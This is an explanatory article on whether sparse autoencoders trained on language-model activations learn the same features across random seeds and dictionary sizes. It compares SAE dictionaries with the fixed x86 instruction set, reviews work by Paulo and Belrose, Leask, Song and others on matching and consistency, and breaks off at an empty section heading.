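# Do sparse autoencoders give a stable vocabulary? How learned features depend on random seed and dictionary size

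## What an instruction set fixes and what a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the numbers the larger network computes between its input and output. The SAE rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long learned list. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as percentage signs after a number, or adverbs like "often" and "sometimes". SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand.

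A disassembler turns a compiled program's bytes back into readable instructions, using a table that the processor's maker has fixed and published. Nobody has published such a table for a neural network. Researchers instead learn a list of features from the network's activations, and that list depends on settings that have nothing to do with the network. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed. On the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, two such SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared lists of different lengths and concluded that no single length gives a unique and complete set of features. A list that changes in these ways may still be useful,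 but how useful depends on which properties of the published table it lacks.

### The instruction set as a contract

The operations that a processor can carry out form the core of its instruction set architecture, or ISA. Most laptops, desktops and servers with Intel or AMD processors use the x86 ISA, in which the byte C3 (hexadecimal for 195) means "return".

Programmers divide their code into procedures, stretches of code that other parts of the program can call and that hand control back when they finish. Suppose a five-byte call instruction sits at address 1000. The processor puts 1005, the address of the next instruction, on top of the stack (an area of memory in which the last item in is the first item out) and jumps to the procedure. At the end of the procedure it reaches the byte C3. According to the entry for *RET* in Intel's manual, the processor then takes the address off the top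 of the stack and loads it into the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, so it continues at 1005. A disassembler that finds C3 at the start of an instruction prints RET, and the engineer who reads the output does not have to interpret the byte.

The table fixes the meaning of a byte only for a given position in an instruction. x86 instructions vary in length, and a C3 that comes in the middle of a longer instruction, rather than at the start, may be part of a number or an address.

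*The Instruction Set Architecture (The ISA)*, a textbook chapter from the University of Texas at Austin, calls an instruction set "a contract between the software and the hardware". The description fits for three reasons.

A chip maker publishes its instruction set in advance. Intel publishes its manuals online, including the full instruction reference, and issues a separate document on instructions planned for future processors. A compiler writer can therefore rely on an instruction before any chip implements it.

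It is also the same for every reader. The reference for Intel's 80386, a mid-1980s processor, lists C3 under *RET* as a near return to the caller, where "near" means that the processor stays in the same code segment. C3 still has that meaning today. AMD's processors follow the same table, and according to a University of Illinois course text, the table has grown since 1978 only in ways that leave old programs working.

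Finally, the chip acts on it. Modern processors reorder instructions internally to save time, but the result must be the same as if the instructions had run one at a time in the order written. So a disassembler's reading is a prediction about what a physical machine will do, and anyone can check it. If the disassembler reads C3 at that position as a return, execution should continue at 1005, and the reading is wrong if it doesn't.

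An instruction set has two imperfections that matter later. First, it describes units but not their purposes. According to the Illinois text, compilers translate for-loops and while-loops into the same instructions, so a disassembler cannot recover which of them the programmer wrote. Even a complete and correct vocabulary for a neural network would similarly leave much of the work of figuring out what the units are for.

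The other imperfection is in the entries themselves. The Texas chapter uses a small teaching instruction set called the LC-3b, which officially has 14 instructions, but its format table has 24 lines. Some of the extra lines are variants of one instruction. Others are special cases, such as NOT, which flips every bit of a number. NOT has the same operation code as XOR, because XOR with a number made up entirely of ones also flips every bit. The list is therefore redundant, and its length depends on how one counts. This does engineers no harm, because they all have the same table and the chip follows it. Redundancy matters much more for somebody who claims to have discovered the units of a system and has no published table to appeal to.

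### From activations to a dictionary

A language model is in one respect more open than a processor, because anyone with the model's weights can read every number it computes. But the numbers come with no explanation of what they stand for.

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer, GPT-2 Small computes 768 numbers for each token. These numbers are the activation at that layer, and you can picture them as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running total that one layer passes to the next, or from the output of an MLP, the feedforward block inside a layer.

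Interpretability researchers first hoped that single neurons would serve as the vocabulary for describing a network. But one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. On this hypothesis, the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. In 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can all be perpendicular, but tens of thousands can be nearly so. When few properties are present at once, the small overlaps rarely add up to a serious error. A neuron that reads one coordinate of this space responds to every property whose direction has a component along that coordinate, even if the properties are unrelated.

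If superposition is correct, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, and the researcher has to recover the directions from the sums. An SAE is a tool for that job. Write x for an activation with d numbers, and F for the number of entries that the SAE is to have. The SAE then computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E has F rows and d columns. Each row is a template. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with each template, adds the bias b, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. This gives z, a list of F non-negative numbers. The decoder matrix D has d rows and F columns, one for each number in z. The decoder multiplies the few columns whose numbers are positive by those numbers, sums them, and adds the bias c to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x.

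A latent consists of one row of E and the matching column of D. The row determines when the latent is active, and the column is the direction it contributes. The columns of D form the SAE's dictionary. Paulo and Belrose reserve the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may represent. This distinction matters when comparing two SAEs, because each has its own rows and columns, and therefore its own latents, but latents in both can represent the same feature.

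Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make a loss as small as possible. In its general form the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is some measure of how far z is from being sparse, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The sparsity term does more than tidy up the result. Take an activation with two numbers, x = (3, 4), and a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Latents 1 and 2 can rebuild x exactly, with activations of 3 and 4. Latent 3 can rebuild it exactly on its own, with an activation of 5. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases and gives no reason to prefer either. If S is the sum of the activations, the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, and training will favour the single latent. Whether the network itself treats (3, 4) as one thing or as two is a separate question,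 which the loss does not settle.

Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and L0 was between 35 and 44 in all of them. In the largest, fewer than one latent in two thousand is active on a typical token.

The main variants of the SAE differ in how they make z sparse. If five latents receive the values 2.1, 0.4, −0.3, 1.5 and 0.9 before σ acts, a ReLU SAE sets the negative value to zero and leaves the other four active. The loss encourages further sparsity through S, which here is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty reduces useful activations along with superfluous ones, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training could also lower the penalty without making z sparser, because doubling the length of a decoder column and halving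 the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by holding every decoder column to length one.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example keeps only 2.1 and 1.5. The researcher chooses L0 directly and needs no sparsity penalty, but every input gets the same number of latents, regardless of its complexity. TopK training usually adds a small auxiliary term for dead latents, which no longer activate on any input. This term trains them to reconstruct what the other latents miss. Researchers have also published SAEs with two other designs. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training and sets activations below it to zero.

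The stability of the dictionary depends on the two remaining settings, dictionary size and seed. The researcher must choose the dictionary size, F, before the loss is defined, and the loss does not indicate which value is right. The seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose changed only these weights between runs and trained every SAE in a comparison on the same data in the same order. The seed would not matter if the loss had a single lowest point and training always reached it, but neither is guaranteed for a network of this kind.

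Unlike a chip's manual, an SAE's dictionary comes after the network it describes, and so do the meanings of its entries. After training, researchers collect passages on which a latent is active and look for what they have in common, or have a language model write the description. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from 40 examples, then scored each description by how well a language model could use it to pick out new passages on which the latent was active. The network itself runs without the dictionary. The nearest thing to a chip acting on its instruction set is an experiment in which researchers replace the true activation with the reconstruction x̂ and let the model continue. Leask and colleagues' SAEs do well on this test. If deleting the activations counts as 0% and leaving them untouched as 100%, the smallest of the eight SAEs preserves 91.5% of GPT-2 Small's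 predictive performance and the largest 98%. But the experiment tests only the sum, so a different set of directions that added up to the same x̂ would get the same score.

### Comparing two dictionaries

Checking whether two training runs produced the same dictionary requires matching their entries, because the entries have no inherent order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a copy of a trained SAE in which the encoder's rows are shuffled and the decoder's columns are shuffled to match. The copy computes exactly the same function and has the same features, yet comparing the two SAEs' matrices number by number would make them seem to have little in common. A latent's number is arbitrary and depends on the starting weights, unlike the x86 number C3, which identifies a particular instruction. The latent for adverbs of frequency was number 1817 in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs and number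 66 in another.

Researchers therefore ignore the numbering and compare directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two decoder directions point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For close matches, it is also a fair guide to how alike two latents' activations are. In a pair of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, Leask and colleagues found that among latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how alike their activations were (R² = 0.87).

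The remaining choice is which latents to compare. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second. The average of these similarities is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. One-to-one matching uses each latent in the second SAE at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility, which would be infeasible for a large dictionary.

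A constructed example shows how the two methods can give different results. The first SAE has three latents, A1 to A3, and the second has three, B1 to B3.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the highest number in each row: 0.95 for A1, 0.80 for A2 and 0.90 for A3. All three are above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the method counts three shared features out of three, with a mean of 0.88. But it matches both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves out B2. One-to-one matching uses each feature only once, and the best pairing is then A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. (Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead lowers the total to 1.80.) Only two of the pairs in the best pairing are above the threshold, and the mean is 0.72.

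Nearest-neighbour matching also gives a different answer when run in the other direction. Starting from the second SAE, the best match for B1 is A1 at 0.95, for B2 it is A2 at only 0.30, and for B3 it is A3 at 0.90, which makes two shared features and a mean of 0.72. The results differ because A1 and A2 are close to each other and the second dictionary covers both with a single latent, B1. Their similarities to B1 are 0.95 and 0.80, so their similarity to each other must be at least 0.57. Nearest-neighbour matching is enough to check whether the other dictionary covers a *region*, but one-to-one matching is better for checking whether the two dictionaries have the same *entries*.

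For dictionaries of equal size, the gap is often small in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the large majority of latents had the same similarity under both methods, and that the share of features they counted as common hardly changed when they switched methods. When the sizes differ, one-to-one matching must leave some latents without a partner. For example, at least half the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 have no partner in a dictionary of 768. Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes, so they use the nearest neighbour.

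The threshold also deserves some suspicion. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two unit vectors at that angle share only about half of their squared length, so a pair that barely passes is far from identical. Paulo and Belrose make their criterion stricter by running the one-to-one matching twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They count a feature as shared only if both runs produce the same pair and both similarities reach 0.7. They also report that matched pairs fall into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so the exact cut-off should have little effect on the count if it lies between them. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after some exploratory analysis, but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Counts of shared features from studies with different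 thresholds are not directly comparable.

A similarity score also needs a zero point, because the best of many random matches is never zero. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With F random directions to choose from, the best match lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the average, which puts it at roughly

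√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 32,768 and d = 768, the standard deviation is 0.036, the best match is about 4.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance level is 0.16. The formula gives a slight overestimate, and the true average is closer to 0.15. These values of F and d match Paulo and Belrose's main experiments, which use SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The low chance level also makes superposition more plausible. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, even the closest neighbour of a typical direction is within about ten degrees of perpendicular to it.

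A mean maximum similarity of 0.16 between two such dictionaries would therefore show no agreement beyond chance, while a single match at 0.7 is more than nineteen standard deviations out, so this kind of chance cannot explain it. Real activations, however, do not fill their space evenly. If nearly all of their variation lay in 100 dimensions, and the latents did too, the formula would put the chance level at 0.46. The figure of 0.16 is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the chance level. A similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 is too high to be pure coincidence, but it might arise only because both dictionaries were fitted to the same unevenly distributed activations.

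### Tests for a reference vocabulary

Leask and colleagues use the term "canonical" for the units of analysis that many interpretability researchers were hoping to find. Canonical units are unique, so there are no alternative versions of the list; complete, so the list includes every feature that is needed; and atomic, so no entry breaks down into smaller ones. If people are to cite the list, each entry must also mean one thing. A dictionary can pass any one of these four tests and fail the others.

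To test whether a dictionary is unique, researchers retrain the autoencoder and check whether the same entries come back. They have to vary the things that ought not to matter, above all the seed, and then match the resulting dictionaries as described above. If everybody used the same seed, data and code, everybody would get the same dictionary, much as everybody who downloads Intel's manual gets the same manual. That dictionary would be a convention, perhaps a convenient one, but the agreement would not show whether its entries belong to the network.

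A dictionary is complete if no entries are missing. There is no master list to check against, so one has to test completeness indirectly, by looking for features that this dictionary lacks but another run or a larger dictionary contains. How much a gap matters depends on the purpose. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers might list every feature in a model and then verify that the model will never lie. One missing feature could defeat that purpose, since it might be the one involved in lying. A researcher who only wants to report that a certain latent is active on legal citations can use a dictionary that lacks other features.

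An entry is not atomic if it can be divided into other entries that make sense by themselves. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example may be such an entry, since it is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Of the properties discussed here, atomicity is the one a reference work could most easily do without. The LC-3b's NOT is only a special case of XOR, and no engineer is misled by it. The Texas chapter uses "atomic" in a different sense, applying it to instructions because a processor carries out all of an instruction or none of it, even if simpler operations could replace the instruction. Atomicity matters more for a neural network, because the claim at issue is that the entries are the pieces from which the network's own representations are built. A divisible entry counts against that claim even if every laboratory has agreed to use it.

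For each entry to have one meaning, a latent must match its label in two ways. The label has to hold wherever the latent is active; otherwise the latent has the same fault as the polysemantic neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace. The latent also has to be active wherever the label holds. A reader who sees that the latent for adverbs of frequency is inactive on a sentence will conclude that the sentence contains no such adverb, just as an engineer who sees no RET in a stretch of disassembled code concludes that the procedure does not return there. High similarity between two dictionaries does not justify that conclusion, because two runs can learn latents whose directions differ by only a few degrees and that are both inactive on the same inputs where the label applies.

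## Paulo and Belrose: the same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, first posted their seed experiment in January 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They worked mainly on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. In each run they trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on this MLP's output, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text dataset Pythia was trained on. The runs differed only in their starting weights.

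### A strict rule for shared features

Paulo and Belrose match latents on both their encoders and their decoders. This matters because each decoder column starts as a copy of the corresponding encoder row but can diverge from it during training. A latent with a decoder similarity of 0.9 but an encoder similarity of 0.65 does not count as matched. This is reasonable, because two latents can add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction and still be active on different inputs.

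By this rule, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The average similarity was 0.72 where a latent had the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 where the partners differed. Since 0.72 is barely above the threshold, some of the pairs found by both matchings probably fell below it. The 42% therefore leaves out latents with a recognizable but looser counterpart.

The lower figure for Llama 3 8B, 30%, comes from two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. That is 32 latents for each of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations, fewer than the 43 per dimension for Pythia. The model, the training text and the absolute number of latents also differ between the two experiments, so the drop from 42% to 30% cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

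### Nine runs

Two runs are not enough to tell whether a missing latent almost never recurs or just happened to be absent once. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and matched all 36 pairs. For every group of runs, they took each SAE in turn and measured the share of its latents that had no counterpart in any other SAE in the group. This share was about 58% with two runs and still about 35% with all nine.

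That is far more than we would expect if all latents were equally unstable. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in any other run, the chance of its being absent from all eight other runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. The actual figure is about 27 times higher, so the latents must differ greatly in how reliably they recur, from those that appear in run after run to the many that almost never reappear.

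Pooling the runs does not produce a single compact list of features either. If 35% of the latents in each dictionary have no counterpart in the others, the nine dictionaries contain roughly 103,000 such latents, more than three times the total number in any one dictionary.

The share was still falling slowly at nine runs. Paulo and Belrose fitted it with a power law, in which the share is proportional to some power of the number of runs. The fit was significantly better when they added a constant, the level the curve approaches as the number of runs grows. They take this to mean that some latents will never have a counterpart. But they fitted the curve to only eight points, from two runs to nine, and over such a short range a very slow decline towards zero looks much like a decline towards a positive constant. The data do show that each additional run accounts for fewer of the remaining latents.

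### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison with other settings and on other models, including GPT-2 and SmolLM, a small open language model.

| Change | Effect on the share of shared features |
|---|---|
| More latents | Falls |
| More active latents per input (higher k) | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| Different layer of Pythia | About constant in the middle layers, lower in the early layers and the last |
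| MLP output instead of residual stream | Higher on SmolLM and GPT-2, but not on Pythia |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK, on GPT-2 | Rises |

In these experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds (first row), which counts against the hope that they will converge on the right answer. Paulo and Belrose also doubted that absorption is the main cause of the differences between seeds, because other researchers had found more absorption at the values of k and training time that gave more overlap here.

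Paulo and Belrose also counted how often each latent was active over 10 million tokens. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the least active had none. Elsewhere in the dictionary, many unpaired latents were active more often than latents with eight counterparts, and frequency tended to fall as average similarity rose. Discarding the rarer latents therefore doesn't isolate the stable part of a dictionary, and the only reliable way to find it is to train more SAEs and compare them.

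### Unpaired latents with clear descriptions

The low overlap would matter less if the unpaired latents were noise, since one could throw them out. To test this, Paulo and Belrose scored the descriptions of all latents in two of the SAEs. The language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct used each description to judge which of 200 passages activated the latent, and half of them did. The detection score is the share of passages it judged correctly, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The average score was 0.72, and half of the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

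One latent in the first SAE responded to the abbreviated country name in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, presumably the "U.S." in a reference such as 347 U.S. 483. Its detection score was 0.865, or 173 correct answers out of 200. Its partner in the second SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and scored 0.56. The first SAE had therefore learned something specific and easy to recognize, but the matching found nothing like it in the second.

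Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose this pair to have one high score and one low score. The pair shows that a clearly describable latent can be missing from another run, but not how often this happens. Latents with counterparts in more runs generally had higher scores, and most latents with low similarity had low or middling scores. Still, a significant fraction of the latents that appeared in only one run scored well.

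The second SAE may also capture the same information without having a matching latent. For example, it may represent Supreme Court citations with several latents that it also uses for other things. All three unpaired examples in Paulo and Belrose's table come from legal text or legal citations. This would be consistent with the two runs dividing legal text differently, but the examples don't show how the second run divided it.

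In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested detection and three other scores on Pythia 160M and a larger model. They found that choices in the scoring procedure affect the results, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs got similar scores whether the language model had been trained or had random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a description can score well by matching a pattern that was already in the text. The Supreme Court latent is a recognizable pattern in Pythia's activations, but its score is not evidence that Pythia uses it.

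### Which claims about true features survive

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They reject the view that these features form a complete list, the same for every run, of what the model really uses.

The experiment is strong evidence against one version of that view, in which the sixth MLP of Pythia has a fixed list of features and this training recipe recovers all of it. If that were true, two runs would return the same features in a different order. They shared 42%, so the recipe does not recover such a list. The experiment also shows that a single run does not find every feature a person could interpret, because each run lacks some of these that another run has.

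The experiment does not show whether a true list of features exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's nonconvex loss function, which has many local optima (settings that no small change improves), and different starting weights lead to different ones. This explanation is about how SAEs train, so a network could still have exactly one correct list of features even if every run stopped at a different, partly wrong approximation.

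Another possibility is that the true list is much longer than 32,768 entries. Each run might then learn the same common features and fill the rest of its dictionary with its own selection of rarer ones. This would produce much the same pattern as in the nine runs, where some latents nearly always recur and many rarely do. Paulo and Belrose mention a third possibility, that some features are not single directions, so each run approximates them with its own set of directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) constructed artificial data in which the true features were known, and the individual latents still changed with the seed.

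The experiment also does not establish that the 42% of latents that recurred are real. Both runs minimized the same loss on the same text, and a loss that rewards sparsity can favour the same composite direction every time, as with (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. Recurrence rules out the seed as the source of a latent, but not the loss or the text.

Paulo and Belrose's claim that the decomposition is useful needs separate evidence, and later work has made it harder to take for granted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights were frozen or could change only slightly during training. One version kept its decoder at the random starting values, so two seeds would agree only at chance level. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on reading known concepts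 from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. A dictionary can evidently do well on such tests without having found anything particular to the network. "Pragmatically useful" should therefore mean that the decomposition is useful for a stated task and does better at it than a random dictionary.

### The earlier results on GPT-2

According to Paulo and Belrose, two earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds. They attribute this higher overlap to those studies' smaller dictionaries and use of ReLU instead of TopK.

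Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart when they compared SAEs of the same size. Their test used the same threshold of 0.7 but was easier to pass, because they looked only for the nearest decoder direction.

In the other study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They plotted the similarity of each latent to its nearest neighbour in a second run and concluded that the two runs had learned similar features. This was a harder test than Paulo and Belrose's in one respect, because the seed changed the sample of training text as well as the starting weights.

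Dictionary size does not explain much here. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than Paulo and Belrose used on Pythia, and about 26,000 were still active at the end of the run they analysed most closely. Architecture is a more likely explanation. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, even at similar sparsity. They suggest that TopK worsens the problem of local optima because it is discontinuous. When two latents swap places around rank k, one drops to zero at once and the other jumps up. The size of ReLU's advantage is disputed. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares the two on Pythia 160M with about 32 active latents and reports a cross-seed consistency score of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK, while TopK gives the better reconstruction.

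ReLU SAEs are not always stable across seeds. Braun and colleagues also trained them "end to end", which required only that GPT-2 make nearly the same predictions when the SAE's output replaced a layer's activations, not that the output match those activations. Two seeds then gave quite different features. When the researchers also required the SAEs to reproduce the activations of later layers, the runs agreed again. This is probably because, as Braun and colleagues also suggest, many different sets of features lead to the same predictions, so a loss that constrains the features less leaves more to the seed.

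### Could more training close the gap?

Researchers normally stop training an SAE when the reconstruction no longer improves. If the dictionary is still changing at that point, two runs may produce different dictionaries only because both ended too early.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every stability score with the score that random dictionaries get on the same measure. In low-compute runs that reused stored activations, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement on when latents are active improved more slowly.

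In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured the delay in a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when the TopK dictionaries agreed no more than chance. Their mean maximum similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level.

Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were well past that stage. The chance level for dictionaries of their size is about 0.16, and the 42% of latents with similarities of at least 0.7 would bring the average to at least 0.29 even if all the others had a similarity of zero. But the SAEs may still have been undertrained at 8 billion tokens, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap.

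*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far features can lag behind reconstruction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data, then used Paulo and Belrose's rule to match each SAE's features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

| Tokens | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: shared | BatchTopK: both matchings choose the same partner |
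|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% | 67% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% | 80% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% | 83% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's. BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, began far behind ReLU but gained faster, so part of TopK's reported instability could be due to slower convergence. These percentages do not measure the effect of the seed, because the SAEs were trained on different amounts of data and may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely by chance in dictionaries with at least 16,384 entries.

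Undertraining could also explain part of why overlap falls as the dictionary grows. If an SAE is trained on N tokens with k of its F latents active on each, a latent gets N × k / F activations to learn from, on average. Doubling F without changing N or k halves that number. Liu varied the dictionary size on Pythia 410M and found that, with enough training, all sizes ended up at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

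Paulo and Belrose found that a higher k reduced the overlap, which is evidence against undertraining as the whole explanation. By the same formula, doubling k doubles the number of activations per latent, so if latents were short of examples, a higher k should have increased the overlap. A higher k also gives the SAE more ways to build the same sum, which would explain the lower overlap.

The early GPT-2 results point in the same direction. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens and Braun and colleagues on about 410 million, roughly a twentieth or less of Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion, and both reported better agreement. Looser tests and ReLU explain some of that, but a shortage of text cannot explain why Paulo and Belrose's runs, which used far more of it, agreed less. Even in Liu's small transformer, similarity levelled off well below 1, and Gerasimov and colleagues still found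 some features unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Undertraining thus probably explains part of the low overlap, and it may explain much of the effect of dictionary size. It is hard to say how much it explains without continuing Paulo and Belrose's own runs until the overlap stops rising. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on growing amounts of data will end up with the same features if, among other conditions, training gets close to the lowest possible loss and all dictionaries with that loss have the same features, apart from their order. More text and longer training may help with the first of these conditions. But if several different dictionaries reach the lowest loss, more text will not make the runs learn the same features.

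## Song and colleagues: conditions under which runs agree

Paulo and Belrose took the low overlap between seeds as a reason to stop expecting a universal list of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat it as a defect that a good choice of architecture and settings can largely fix. They report agreement of about 0.80 between runs of TopK SAEs on two language models. They also want researchers who design, compare or publish SAEs to routinely report agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They reply to Paulo and Belrose that even a purely pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science when its parts are stable.

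The 0.80 is an average similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose's 42% is a share of latents, so comparing the two results requires first converting one figure into the other.

### A score for whole dictionaries

Song and colleagues call two dictionaries strongly consistent if they are the same apart from the order and scale of their columns. In symbols,

D₂ = D₁PΛ

where P reorders the columns and Λ multiplies each of them by some number other than zero. Real runs never match this well, so Song and colleagues also define a score for how close they come, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the average absolute cosine similarity after the best one-to-one matching:

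PW-MCC(D₁, D₂) = (1/F) · max over π of Σᵢ |cos(uᵢ, v_π(i))|

Here uᵢ is column i of the first dictionary, and the matching π pairs it with column v_π(i) of the second. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are strongly consistent. For the three-latent example in the first section, it is 0.72, the mean over the one-to-one matching. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

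The absolute value can make the score slightly too high for SAEs, because it counts two exactly opposite directions as a perfect match. This is correct for methods that allow negative activations, where flipping both the direction and the activation's sign changes nothing. But an SAE's activations are never negative, so a latent with the opposite direction changes the reconstruction in the opposite way. Such pairs are probably rare among thousands of latents.

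Paulo and Belrose report average similarities of 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest, so we can estimate how their SAEs would have done on Song and colleagues' score. The first group must include at least the 42% of latents that they counted as shared, which puts the overall average between about 0.49 and 0.72. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored 0.82, and 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. Song and colleagues' runs therefore agreed better, and the choice of score explains only part of the contrast.

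### When only one dictionary fits the data

Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on an older theorem about sparse sums. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a list of F directions. The theorem concerns whether a different list of F directions could also produce the same activations as sums of at most k directions.

If the answer is to be no, different combinations must at least give different sums. This requirement is called the spark condition. Call a list of latent activations k-sparse if at most k of its numbers differ from zero. A dictionary D meets the spark condition at k if, for any two k-sparse lists f and f′,

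Df = Df′ implies f = f′

This amounts to requiring that any 2k columns of D be linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. The first section's dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meets the condition at k = 1 because no two of its directions lie on the same line. It fails at k = 2 because the activation (3, 4) can be built either from the first two directions or from the third alone.

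Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the spark condition makes the dictionary unique, given enough suitable examples. For example, when k = 1, each example is a multiple of a single column, so F examples, one per column, include all F directions. Any other dictionary that reproduces them using one column per example must contain the same directions.

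For larger k, let C(F, k) be the number of ways to choose k columns out of F. Hillar and Sommer construct a set of

N = k · C(F, k)²

k-sparse lists with a special property. Take any dictionary D that meets the spark condition and use it to turn these lists into activations. Every other dictionary of F columns that reproduces those activations exactly, with at most k columns for each, is then D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

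The proof generates k · C(F, k) examples for each choice of k columns. A rival dictionary has only C(F, k) choices of k columns, so at least k of the examples from one choice must also share a choice in the rival. Those k examples determine a k-dimensional subspace, which both groups of columns must span. If all these subspaces match, the columns match too. With k = 2, for example, each pair of columns spans a plane, and a column that belongs to two pairs lies on the line where their planes cross.

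### Do SAEs meet the premises?

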